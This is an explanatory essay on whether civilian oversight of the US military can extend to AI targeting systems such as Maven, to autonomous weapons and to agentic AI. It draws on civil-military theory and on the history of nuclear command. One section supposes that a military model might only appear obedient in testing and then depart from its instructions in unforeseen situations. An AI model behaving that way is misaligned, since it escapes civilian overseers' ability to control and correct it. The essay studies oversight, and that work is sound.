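# Would Civilian Control of the Military Extend to Advanced Military AI?

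## What is civilian control, and what would it have to cover?

Civilian control of the military means that civilian political leaders, not officers, make the final decisions on military policy and the use of force. It addresses an old worry that whoever holds the weapons could overrule everyone else. The framers of the US Constitution shared that worry, so they put an elected president in command and gave Congress the power to declare war and fund it. Since 2017, the US military has used artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing part of its analysis and targeting. Civilians now have to control software as well, using institutions that developed to control soldiers.

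For example, on March 9, 2026, Steve Feinberg, the US deputy secretary of defense, directed the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. Maven is software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence and sensor data on a digital map and speeds up the choice of targets. That status gives Maven its own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.) Every combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs US operations, already used the software by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

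### Who answers to whom

Suppose an analyst at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, sees a building that Maven has marked as a possible target. The analyst checks it and passes it on, and an officer with the authority to order the strike does so. That authority comes from the combatant commander, a four-star general or admiral. The U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* sections let this commander employ the forces as he or she thinks necessary and set the chain of command among subordinates. The commander answers to the secretary of defense, who answers to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass orders along but does not command anyone.

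The software reached the analyst through a separate line of responsibility. Neither Feinberg nor the chief digital and AI officer, whose office now runs the Maven program, is in the operational chain of command. The AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to an undersecretary, one level further down, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The people who carry out strikes and the people who choose, test and pay for the software therefore answer to different officials, and the two lines meet only at the secretary of defense. If a bad recommendation led to a bad strike, each side could plausibly blame the other.

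Congress and the voters also exercise civilian control, alongside the president. Congress funds the forces, writes the laws that govern them and can demand explanations. Voters can replace both the president and the legislators. Accountability is more direct in a parliamentary democracy such as Britain, because the defence secretary sits in the legislature and the government falls if it loses a vote of confidence.

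No president or defense secretary could review every target in a large air campaign, so civilians set aims and rules, and officers apply them. Software now does some of that work. U.S. Department of Defense (2018) doctrine defined targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the right response to them, and tied a target's importance to what striking it would contribute to the commander's objectives. A program that ranks targets therefore applies someone's view of the war's aims, which civilians are supposed to set.

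### Control without accountability

Kuehn and Levy (2021), in *Mobilizing Force*, define civilian control as the ability of political leaders to decide both what the military should do and what it does, and to oversee its actions. In a democracy, they see this control as having a horizontal and a vertical side. On the horizontal side, the executive decides without undue military influence, while the legislature and the courts check the executive. On the vertical side, elections, the press and civil society tie military decisions to citizens.

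Much of this is better called democratic accountability, which is the ability of legislatures, courts and voters to learn what the executive and the military did, judge it and impose consequences. A country can have civilian control without it. China's armed forces obey the Communist Party, which voters cannot remove. The United States is a milder and more disputed case. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, the law professor Rosa Brooks (2025) lists the officers whom President Trump dismissed in the first months of his second term, among them the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. She concludes, as a warning, that "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military". A military that promptly carries out every presidential order meets the definition of civilian control, but its promptness makes things worse if Congress cannot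 learn of those orders or stop them.

Feinberg's memo meets the narrow definition too, since a civilian appointee made the decision, but accountability for it is less clear. When DefenseScoop asked about the transfer of oversight of Maven from an intelligence agency to the AI office, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operations security. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that this explanation was hard to reconcile with the strike videos the defense secretary was posting online.

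Neither civilian control nor accountability guarantees wise decisions. In a September 2022 open letter on civilian control, reprinted in National Defense University's *Civil-Military Module Discussion Questions*, eight former defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs wrote that elected civilians "have the right to be wrong". Officers may argue against a lawful order they think foolish, but they must carry it out, and the civilians must then take responsibility for the consequences.

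Civilian control also requires more than obedience. The political scientist Risa Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, points out that open defiance is rare in democratic militaries, and she treats civilian control as a process in which civilians and their staffs regularly question what the military plans and does. In India, civil servants have firm authority over the military but engage with it little and often discount officers' expertise. Research by Anit Mukherjee that Brooks cites links this to worse procurement, planning and operations. With AI, an official could similarly have full legal power to approve a targeting system without knowing how it ranks targets.

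### The tools civilians hold

The president and the defense secretary can give orders that are binding within the law, and they can choose and remove people. The president picks the combatant commanders and the civilian heads of the services, and the Senate must confirm them. This gives legislators a say in who holds power, but that say has gaps. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Army and the Navy both had acting secretaries in September 2026.

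Congress's oldest means of controlling the military is funding. The Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so the executive must regularly ask for more money. This control works best when legislators can see what they are paying for. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, estimates that the military has spent at least $75 billion on AI programs since 2016, not counting secret programs. The Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to directly track what the combatant commands spend. Feinberg's memo may help here, because a program with its own budget line is easier to question and cut.

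Congress can also write the rules. It set today's chain of command by law in 1986, after failed operations in Iran and Lebanon exposed confusion over who was in charge. A Senate committee's draft of the defense policy act for 2027 would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

Civilians also exercise control through inquiry. Committees can compel officers and officials to testify, with narrow exceptions such as executive privilege. Auditors and inspectors general examine programs in more depth than a hearing allows, but they need time. A Senate committee requested GAO's report on responsible AI in a 2024 committee report, and GAO published it in October 2026. Between January and September 2026 alone, the number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

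Courts can declare an order or a policy illegal, and the military must then refuse to carry it out. This is the most decisive tool of civilian control, but judges can use it only in cases that reach them.

### Three uses of military AI

Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. For the purposes of control, these uses fall into three groups, though the distinctions between them are not sharp.

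Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or plans and leave the formal decision to a person. Maven is the leading example. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The Pentagon's AI chief told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during that year's war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Harper, who reported the remark, does not say how many of those targets the software had found.

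Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, told the public in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. At that pace, much depends on what the human does before approving a strike. Speed is also no proof of quality. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after it was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The finding concerns an early version in one country and does not prove that Maven caused the rise. Still, it puts the burden of proof on those who promise more careful strikes.

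Such systems can also take on a larger role without any new purchase. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Maven, as a program of record, could in theory become a command-and-control platform, with staff "doing targeting off of it" instead of handing its suggestions to people for review, as they do now. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

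An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Pentagon policy separates it from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The policy also has a middle category for weapons that act by themselves while an operator watches and can step in. These distinctions and the following examples come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, reportedly uses AI to pick out and attack targets even without a radio link to an operator.

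A weapon's category depends on its users' rules as well as its engineering. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission unaided, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to approve each attack. A military could drop that step by changing a procedure, so a legislator who inspected the drone would learn what it can do but very little about what its users allow it to do.

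People use the phrase "autonomous weapons" for very different machines, which makes this harder for outsiders to follow. In July 2026, Just Security interpreted US policy as authorizing no offensive, fully autonomous weapons and knew of no report to the contrary. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the Iran war said that US forces were using some "new autonomous weapons" in the war. Both could be right if they meant different machines.

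Software agents, or agentic AI, are programs that pursue a goal through a series of steps, such as drafting and testing a plan, tasking other systems, or acting inside computer networks, including the enemy's. The Pentagon uses of AI that GAO examined included agentic AI. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents work alongside staff and suggest courses of action to commanders. Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so Scale AI's account is better evidence that such agents are for sale than that they work. An agent that writes a strike plan is not a weapon, but once it starts carrying out the plan, it is doing more than supporting a decision. This leaves a gap in policy, because it is unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would put such an agent.

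### Five tests

Whether civilian control extends to any of these systems comes down to five practical questions.

1. Can civilians set the limits? A rule has to hold up in the field. Just Security imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. May the swarm now hunt them one by one? US policy gives no clear answer, and where civilians leave such a point open, an operator or a programmer will settle it.

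2. Can they see what happened? Somebody has to keep a record of what the software recommended and what people did with it, and the record has to reach overseers outside the command that made the strike.

3. Can they understand it? A complete log may still not explain why one building ranked above another. Risa Brooks observes that civilians lack the structured military education that officers get, and that the staffs of congressional committees are sometimes overburdened or short of expertise. AI gives them a second technical field to master. Time is short as well: critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, as reported by Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

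4. Can they stop it? This covers the single weapon and the whole program. Nobody can call back a drone that has lost its radio link, unless its makers planned for that. A system with 100,000 users is hard to withdraw for other reasons, and the former official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought that making Maven the military's main command platform would lock the Pentagon in for a decade.

5. Can they punish failure? An officer can lose a command or face a court-martial, and a politician can lose office. Software has nothing to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the people or companies that built, approved or used it. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack. Risa Brooks adds that disciplining individuals is not enough, because the institution must also correct whatever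 led them to act as they did. With AI that could mean withdrawing a model, or retraining the staff who trusted it.

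## Why do armed forces obey civilians, and do those reasons hold for AI?

Generals in established democracies almost never openly defy a defense minister, even though the generals command the weapons. Scholars have three main explanations, each set out in a book about American officers. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) attributes obedience to professional pride, Morris Janowitz's *The Professional Soldier* (1960) to the values soldiers share with the society around them, and Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) to the chance of getting caught and punished. All three are about people, who have careers, reputations and families. A program that ranks targets has none of these, so it matters how much of each explanation still applies once software takes over a soldier's work.

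### Huntington's bargain

Huntington asked how a country could have armed forces strong enough to win its wars and still be sure that they would obey. He proposed objective control, which secures obedience by giving a professional, politically neutral officer corps autonomy in its own field. Civilians decide whether to fight and for what goals, but they let officers decide how, and in return officers stay out of politics. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's ideas would work in Africa, quotes Huntington's claim that truly professional officers will serve whichever civilians hold power legitimately.

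Huntington explains obedience by professionalism but counts obedience as part of being professional, so his explanation is circular. *Agency Theory* suggests avoiding the circle by treating obedience as an exchange, in which officers obey because civilians leave their field alone. This claim can be checked against history, and the Cold War counts against it. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that civilians habitually intruded into military matters in those years and that the officer corps became more political. American officers kept obeying even though they did not get the autonomy that was supposed to secure their obedience. Huntington had also believed that the United States could not stay secure without trading its liberal values for conservative ones. Instead, the country expanded civil rights and social welfare and still outlasted the Soviet Union.

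In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks grants that Huntington's norms produce skilled officers who defer to civilians, but she argues that the same norms also undermine themselves. An officer who believes that professionals are apolitical by definition has no reason to ask whether his own conduct is political. Among veterans who had served at high levels, the share who thought an officer could properly resign in protest over an unwise order rose from 28 percent in the late 1990s to 63 percent by 2013. A senior general who resigns over a president's plan makes the plan harder to carry out, so the resignation is a political act whatever the general intends. Yet more than a third of the officers whom Gregory Foster surveyed at the National Defense University did not think that even mass resignations would be a crisis.

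Brooks's point that civilian control takes more than obedience also counts against Huntington. Huntington wrote that officers can be justified in disobeying an order that is absurd by military standards and has no political side. In the same 2013 survey, 23 percent said that an officer should resist carrying out an unwise order even at the risk of a court-martial. Brooks argues more broadly that Huntington's norms encourage officers to regard civilian questions about operations as trespassing. Some civilians share that view. In his first term, President Trump gave commanders wide freedom over raids and air strikes and said he was letting the military do its job. This gave civilians less say over what the military did, even though nobody disobeyed an order.

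Her last paradox is that officers who concentrate on operations can succeed at them but feel little responsibility for winning the war. General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops in Afghanistan in 2009. Ten years later, he said that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that, as a "technician", he had needed the soldiers to reach his operational objectives.

Eliot Cohen criticized the same bargain from the civilian side. His *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all ignored the advice to set goals and then step back. According to an essay in the Claremont Review of Books, they questioned their generals in detail throughout their wars and promoted men who disagreed with them. Cohen called this the "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word. He thought President Johnson and his defense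 secretary, Robert McNamara, had immersed themselves in the wrong details of the Vietnam War and never tested the strategy of attrition against what was happening in the field. He therefore did not accept Vietnam as proof that civilian meddling is dangerous.

Iraq was a harder case for Cohen. In 2003 he credited Donald Rumsfeld's persistent questioning of the war plan with a swift victory with fairly few losses. Two years later, with his own son about to deploy, he told the *Washington Post* that he had not foreseen how badly the government would handle the occupation. Rumsfeld had asked many questions about the invasion, but civilian and military leaders had treated its aftermath as secondary. Constant questioning helps only if leaders ask about the right things, and the four leaders Cohen used as models were exceptional politicians.

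Civilians cannot strike Huntington's bargain with software, which has no desire for autonomy and gives up nothing by staying out of politics. His line between political and military matters is also harder to draw. Suppose a program lists a building as a target when it estimates at least an 80 percent chance that fighters are inside, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 70 percent. The list gets longer and contains more mistakes. On paper, this is a technical adjustment within the military's field, but it is also a political decision about how many wrongly chosen buildings the country is prepared to bomb. Cohen's rule that civilians may probe any detail fits this case much better than Huntington's division, but it helps only if civilians know the threshold exists.

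### Janowitz and the ties to society

Janowitz doubted that officers could or should live apart from politics. He argued that war and peace were becoming hard to tell apart and that armies were turning into "constabulary forces", closer to police than to the mass armies of the world wars. He thought officers in such a force needed to understand politics and should absorb many of the values of the society they serve. Education and a code of military honor would then keep them loyal. *The Armed Forces Officer* (Swain and Pierce, 2017), the official American handbook for officers, contains some of the same thinking. It describes two bonds, the oath to "support and defend" the Constitution and the fit between the services' values and those of the wider society.

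Feaver objected that Janowitz had changed the reason given for obedience without explaining how obedience works from day to day. Officers submit voluntarily in both accounts, in Huntington's because civilians leave them alone and in Janowitz's because they share civilian values. Neither Huntington nor Janowitz says much about what a defense secretary should do when the generals favor a different budget.

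The ties between armed forces and civilian society have also weakened. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) quoted Janowitz's complaint that civilian society "prefers to remain uninformed" about the military. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Brooks notes in her article on democracies that nearly 80 percent of those who now join the U.S. forces have a relative who served, and that half the respondents in a 2023 Army survey knew little or nothing about military service. The Australian Army Research Centre sees a similar drift in Australia, where professional soldiers have arguably grown apart from society since the Vietnam War. Both countries' forces still obey civilians, so shared values can hardly be the only reason they do.

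A language model absorbs many of society's values from the human writing it learns from, but it isn't a member of society. It won't go home after the war or have to explain itself to a neighbor. Replacing people with software also removes their ties to society. In the Army demonstration described earlier, 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Those 2,000 had friends, families and representatives in Congress, and some of them would have talked if the work had gone badly. With a staff of 20, far fewer people are in a position to notice a problem.

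### Feaver's model

Feaver treated the problem as a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. *Agency Theory* compares this to taking a car to a mechanic. The owner cannot tell what is wrong and has to rely on the advice of someone who earns more from a bigger repair. Similarly, a general who dislikes a mission can exaggerate the number of troops it would need.

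In Feaver's terms, an agent is working when he does what the principal asked and shirking when he does what he prefers instead, however much effort he puts in. The economist Garrett Wood gives an example in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (2026). Civilians once directed the US Air Force to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but the Air Force drew up plans to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union because it preferred that kind of war.

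Civilians can respond by watching more closely. The least intrusive methods are choosing officers carefully and offering to supervise less in exchange for good behavior. In fire-alarm oversight, civilians wait for outsiders such as the press, think tanks or a rival service to report a problem. Police-patrol oversight is more intrusive and involves regular audits, hearings and compulsory reports. The most intrusive method is taking back authority they had delegated. When civilians find shirking, they can cut a budget, force an officer to retire at a lower rank, or leave the matter to a court-martial.

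Feaver doubted the economists' usual assumption that a principal who catches an agent misbehaving will punish him. Presidents often do not punish generals, because generals are popular and have friends in Congress. Bessner and Lorber (2012) compared two clear cases of insubordination in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*. Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, while Colin Powell kept his post after he scuttled Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They found that punishment depended partly on how important the issue was to the president.

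A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out much of Feaver's own model, such as the cost of monitoring. The agent obeys when

probability of detection × probability of punishment × penalty > gain from shirking.

Let the gain be 10 in every case, and let civilians punish half of the shirking they detect.

| Case | Detection | Punishment | Penalty | Expected cost | Agent's choice |
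|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50 | 7.5 | shirks |
| Strong monitoring | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 15 | obeys |
| Opaque system, double penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | shirks |

With a penalty of 50, the agent starts to obey once detection rises above 0.4. If opacity lowers detection to 0.1, doubling the penalty is not enough, and civilians would need one above 200. Even if they punished every act of disobedience they detected, a penalty of 100 would bring the expected cost to exactly 10, which leaves the agent indifferent. Legislators who react to a scandal by raising penalties may therefore achieve very little if the conduct is still hard to detect.

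The gain on the right-hand side can change too, for the reasons Huntington and Janowitz gave. An officer who takes pride in obeying, or who wants much the same things as the civilians, gains less from shirking. If the gain falls from 10 to 4, an expected cost of 5 outweighs it, and even the officer in the last row obeys. Feaver allowed for this by counting honor among an officer's preferences, and he later gave it more weight. In *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025), he judged that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice", and that thirty years of American experience showed the importance of norms.

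Others have objected to the picture of officers as calculating shirkers. Hooker, in *Soldiers of the State*, calls the view that American civilian control is dangerously eroded "badly overwrought". *Principled Agents* (2017) keeps Feaver's framework but adds that each service's culture influences how its officers behave. Feaver thought his theory applied only where the military accepts that civilians may punish it. *Agency Theory* disagrees, pointing out that outsiders can punish an army that does not accept this, as when southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup.

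### Who pays when the agent is software?

Software has nothing to lose, so its penalty in the formula is zero, and no amount of monitoring will make it obey to avoid punishment. Engineers can correct it and commanders can switch it off, which may be enough, but only if someone is willing to do so.

The people whom incentives can influence form a chain of delegation. A primer from Air University, the US Air Force's school, describes the public as delegating to the government and the government to the military. Military AI adds a program office that buys the system and a company that builds it. At each step, the people lower in the chain know more than those above them.

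Civilians might order an officer who approves targets to check every AI recommendation carefully, even when there are dozens a day. Skipping the check saves a lot of time and is hard to detect, because most strikes look the same to superiors whether or not anyone checked. Wood observes that civilians who oversee the service chiefs already struggle to tell shirking from bad luck. AI adds another possible explanation for a bad strike, software error, which an officer who skipped the check can always offer. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, Risa Brooks warned that AI opens new opportunities for shirking, and that civilians may have more cause to fear that officers are "hiding behind the technology".

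With a supplier, the weak term is more likely to be the probability of punishment. Losing the contract is a heavy penalty for a company that has oversold its product, but officials will hesitate to cancel if the military has built its daily work around that product. If the chance of punishment in the strong-monitoring case is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected penalty drops from 15 to 3. The former official who feared that Maven would lock the Pentagon in for a decade was describing this problem. The program office is supposed to supervise the company, but its own budget depends on the program's success.

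Software is much easier to supervise than a general in one respect, because its reasoning can be replayed. If someone has kept the data and the version of the program that was used, an auditor can rerun it, change one input and see whether the recommendation changes. Civilians could then be more likely to detect disobedience than they ever were with a human staff. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued, however, that officers who see their autonomy disappearing under new monitoring technology will bargain more over the resources the president commits to a crisis. Commanders whose every click is recorded might likewise agree to a mission only on generous terms.

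AI could also shorten the chain of command, which might help civilians get what they asked for. Brooks imagined a commander telling an AI system simply to "protect the carrier", with no subordinate commanders in between. Wood borrows a calculation from the economist Gordon Tullock. If an organization has ten levels and people at each level carry out 90 percent of their orders, the wishes of the person at the top reach the bottom only 35 percent of the time. With three levels, Tullock's arithmetic gives 73 percent.

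This gain has drawbacks that the arithmetic does not include. Human failures to follow orders are scattered, so one battalion may misread an instruction that the next gets right, but copies of one program will all misread it in the same way on the same day. Some of the missing 65 percent also comes from people declining to do something stupid or illegal, and a democracy may want to keep those refusals.

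Wood's own remedy is competition. Civilians find it hard to judge the services because each does a different job, so he would let their jobs overlap and compare the results. During Vietnam, when the Joint Chiefs wanted another 90,000 servicemen, the head of the Marine Corps broke with them and offered President Johnson a plan that needed 5,000 Marines. Johnson took it. The war's outcome gives little reason to think he chose well, but he did get an alternative he would not otherwise have seen. Overseers of AI could similarly run two companies' systems on the same intelligence and investigate where they disagree. This would work less well if both systems had learned from the same examples, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

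### Could engineers build the obedience in?

An engineer might find all this supervision roundabout, arguing that officers need norms because nobody can design an officer, whereas people do design AI. Developers already use alignment training, the part of training that shapes how a model behaves more than what it knows. They could train a military model to follow lawful civilian direction, stay within its limits and report its own mistakes. In the formula, this would cut the gain from shirking to zero, so it would hardly matter that software cannot suffer a penalty.

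There are good reasons to think AI might obey civilians more reliably than officers do. A model has no pension, no branch of the military whose interests it might promote, and no prospect of a political career after retirement. Testers can put it through thousands of staged crises before anyone relies on it, which no selection board can do with a colonel. If the training works, every copy of the model will have the same disposition to obey.

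It is hard to know how well a model's training will carry over to new situations. Developers train and test a model on situations they have thought of, but war involves many that they didn't anticipate. A model that stops at a boundary in every exercise may have learned the boundary's purpose, or only what the exercises looked like. The difference may become clear when the radio link fails or two orders conflict. Today's training methods are imperfect, and good behavior in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a very different one.

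Militaries have faced a version of this problem with people. Brooks quotes William Rapp, a general who once headed the Army War College, as saying that American officers are taught Huntington's separation of the military from politics from their time as junior lieutenants. Yet when Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 Army officers, a quarter thought it appropriate for active-duty troops to criticize elected officials in public, and a third saw no need for limits on their public political expression. Either these officers did not see that their views conflicted with the rule, or they did not think their profession required them to follow it. Brooks faults Huntington for relying on obedience to a vague principle and doing little to explain its purpose. The parallel with software is loose, since people and models learn in very different ways. But it does suggest that people can be taught a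 rule for years without absorbing it, and testers should not assume that a model has absorbed one either.

Her point about self-image also applies to AI. Officers who are sure they are apolitical stop checking whether they are, and military leaders see no need for a program to keep them so. If a model is certified as "aligned", the office that bought it may likewise assume that its good behavior is built in and start to see audits as a waste of money.

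Designers would also have to decide whom the model obeys. American officers answer to both the president and Congress. The Senate confirms the service chiefs, and the law lets them speak to Congress. Wood regards this as a weakness in presidential control because officers can play the president and Congress off against each other. For democratic accountability it is closer to a strength, since Congress hears things that the president would prefer it did not. A model trained to be perfectly loyal to the chain of command would give Congress no information unless an official allowed it to. Its designers could instead require it to keep a record that legislators can read, but that is a constitutional decision, and a company or a program office would be making it in a technical specification.

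Designed behavior, then, seems able at most to do part of what norms do in the formula, by making the system less likely to depart from its instructions. It cannot show overseers that the system has followed those instructions, and it does not change the incentives of the officer, the program office or the supplier.

### Advice that civilians cannot check

Civilians rely on officers for advice as well as obedience, and that advice can shape their decisions. *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations* (Bland, 1999) describes the problem that officers and defense officials hold a monopoly on technical expertise and also carry out the policy, which gives them an opportunity to interpret it. AI could either weaken or strengthen that monopoly.

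Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expected civilians to find it harder to overrule military advice. Before the invasion of Iraq, the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that stabilizing the country would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, could easily dismiss the figure because it was one man's judgment. Echevarria asks what would have happened if an analysis of many past wars had supported it. Civilians would still have had the legal right to overrule the general, but they would have had little to gain by using it and a great deal to lose if they were wrong. Cohen's unequal dialogue would become more equal, or tip toward the military. Echevarria calls his essay speculative and asks whether a more equal dialogue might be good for the republic.

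Brooks, in War on the Rocks, thought that civilian leaders, such as a president, might instead ignore an AI's advice about a war if it was puzzling and came with no explanation. She recalled the 2016 match in which Google's AlphaGo program baffled a champion of the board game Go with a move that nobody could explain, in a game it went on to win.

Which reaction is more reasonable depends on the kind of question. Echevarria's model of useful analytics is a football team that consults its numbers before deciding whether to gamble on a fourth down. Fourth downs come up in every game, so the team soon learns whether the numbers are reliable. Similarly, a program that identifies vehicles in photographs makes thousands of identifications, and people can check a sample. It is much harder to check a program's estimate of how many troops it takes to stabilize a country. Wood, following Tullock, notes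 that wars are too rare to be a reliable test even of military leaders, and the same is true for the software that advises them. A president can learn almost nothing about how well a program analyzes an insurgency from its record at identifying trucks, though a good record may well make the program more convincing.

AI also makes the amount of staff work behind military advice a poor sign of the effort that went into it. Early in the Second World War, Roosevelt came to prefer British military advice to that of his own chiefs, largely because the British had more staff studies behind their plans. Until he could compare the two, he had not noticed how little work the Americans had done. A long study used to show that a staff had spent weeks on a problem, but a language model can now produce one in minutes.

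In other ways the same tools help civilians. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained in 2015 that officers expect a clear objective, prepare a high-risk, a medium-risk and a low-risk option, and recommend the middle one. Politicians want to see what is possible before they settle on a goal. A staff with AI could give them twenty options the same day and work out what each would cost. Wood reports that the Pentagon runs hundreds of wargames a year, and that senior people often don't read the reports, which can be hundreds of pages long. A model can summarize them all for civilians, although someone who reads only the summary can't see what it leaves out.

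Civilians could also buy their own analysis, as both Echevarria and Brooks foresaw. Echevarria worried that the company selling it would become an expensive third voice in the dialogue. The price looks like less of an obstacle now that general-purpose models are widely available, and a congressional aide can ask one to find the weak assumptions in a plan. But the aide may not have the plan. Wood writes that the Joint Chiefs have refused to give the secretary of defense the logs of their deliberations, which preserved their advantage over the person who monitors them. In a May 2019 internal memo, the Pentagon set conditions on sharing operational plans and orders with Congress, and told officials to offer a "summary briefing" instead of the documents. A legislator who uses a model to analyze such a briefing can examine only what the Pentagon chose to include.

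## How did civilians control nuclear weapons, and what carries over to AI?

Nuclear weapons gave American officers a similar advantage in knowledge long before AI did. In the 1950s, the Air Force staff in Omaha who chose bomber targets knew far more about how a nuclear war would go than the presidents who would have to order it. Over about twenty years, civilians responded with controls on the weapons, the people who handled them and the war plans. Some of these controls worked and others existed mostly on paper, and outsiders often took decades to find out which.

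### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to work without such an order. Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of who has held American nuclear weapons since 1945. The two demands conflict because deterrence depends on retaliation being certain, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. An enemy who could kill the president or cut the telephone lines might hope to escape a counterattack. To prevent this, a government can let more people fire the weapons and put fewer locks on them, but each such step makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that the commands in charge of the weapons "have been asked to do the impossible" (reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

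Feaver distinguished two ways of handling the dilemma. Under assertive control, civilians keep the weapons or the means of using them, which favors "never". Under delegative control, they give both to officers and rely on instructions and trust, which favors "always".

Designers of military AI face the same choice when they decide what a drone should do if it loses its radio link. If it turns back, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, it may attack something after the reason for the attack has gone, and nobody can stop it. A single drone mistake does far less damage than a nuclear one would, but the choice comes up on every flight.

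### Civilian custody

Presidential control of the bomb began on August 10, 1945, the day after the United States bombed Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, when the next bomb would be ready. Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Their exchange is the earliest item in President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a collection of records on nuclear command.

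A year later, Congress took the weapons away from the military. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took charge of the bombs and the factories at the start of 1947. The Air Force had the planes and the crews, but the commission would hand over a bomb only on the president's order. When the defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked for custody in 1948, President Truman refused. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman did not want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

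The design of the early bombs made this arrangement practical. Crews stored them without their nuclear cores, so civilians could keep the cores while the military held everything else. Keeping the cores separate also made the bombs slow to use, which worried commanders after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and war broke out in Korea in 1950. Truman gave the Air Force nine complete bombs in 1951, and Eisenhower transferred most of the arsenal. By the end of the 1950s, engineers were building weapons with the core sealed inside, so civilians could no longer hold it separately. President Johnson turned over the last finished weapons in 1967.

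### Authority given in advance

Eisenhower also delegated some of his authority to use nuclear weapons through predelegation, which lets commanders act in stated circumstances without a further order. He approved it for the air defense of the United States in the mid-1950s and extended it to other emergencies in May 1957. Burr (2001) published the resulting instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. They covered a few kinds of major attack, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

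Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself for about two years. In June 1958, he objected that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each of them to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

The result still gave officers a great deal of power. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with ordinary tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Burr notes that Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it because it fitted his idea of deterrence. Presidents also had a safety case for predelegation, since a commander with written limits may be safer than one who has to improvise. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear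 Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates the approval of instructions for top commanders to late 1959, and other papers the Archive released indicate that presidents wanted to prevent impulsive use and reduce the danger of an all-out exchange.

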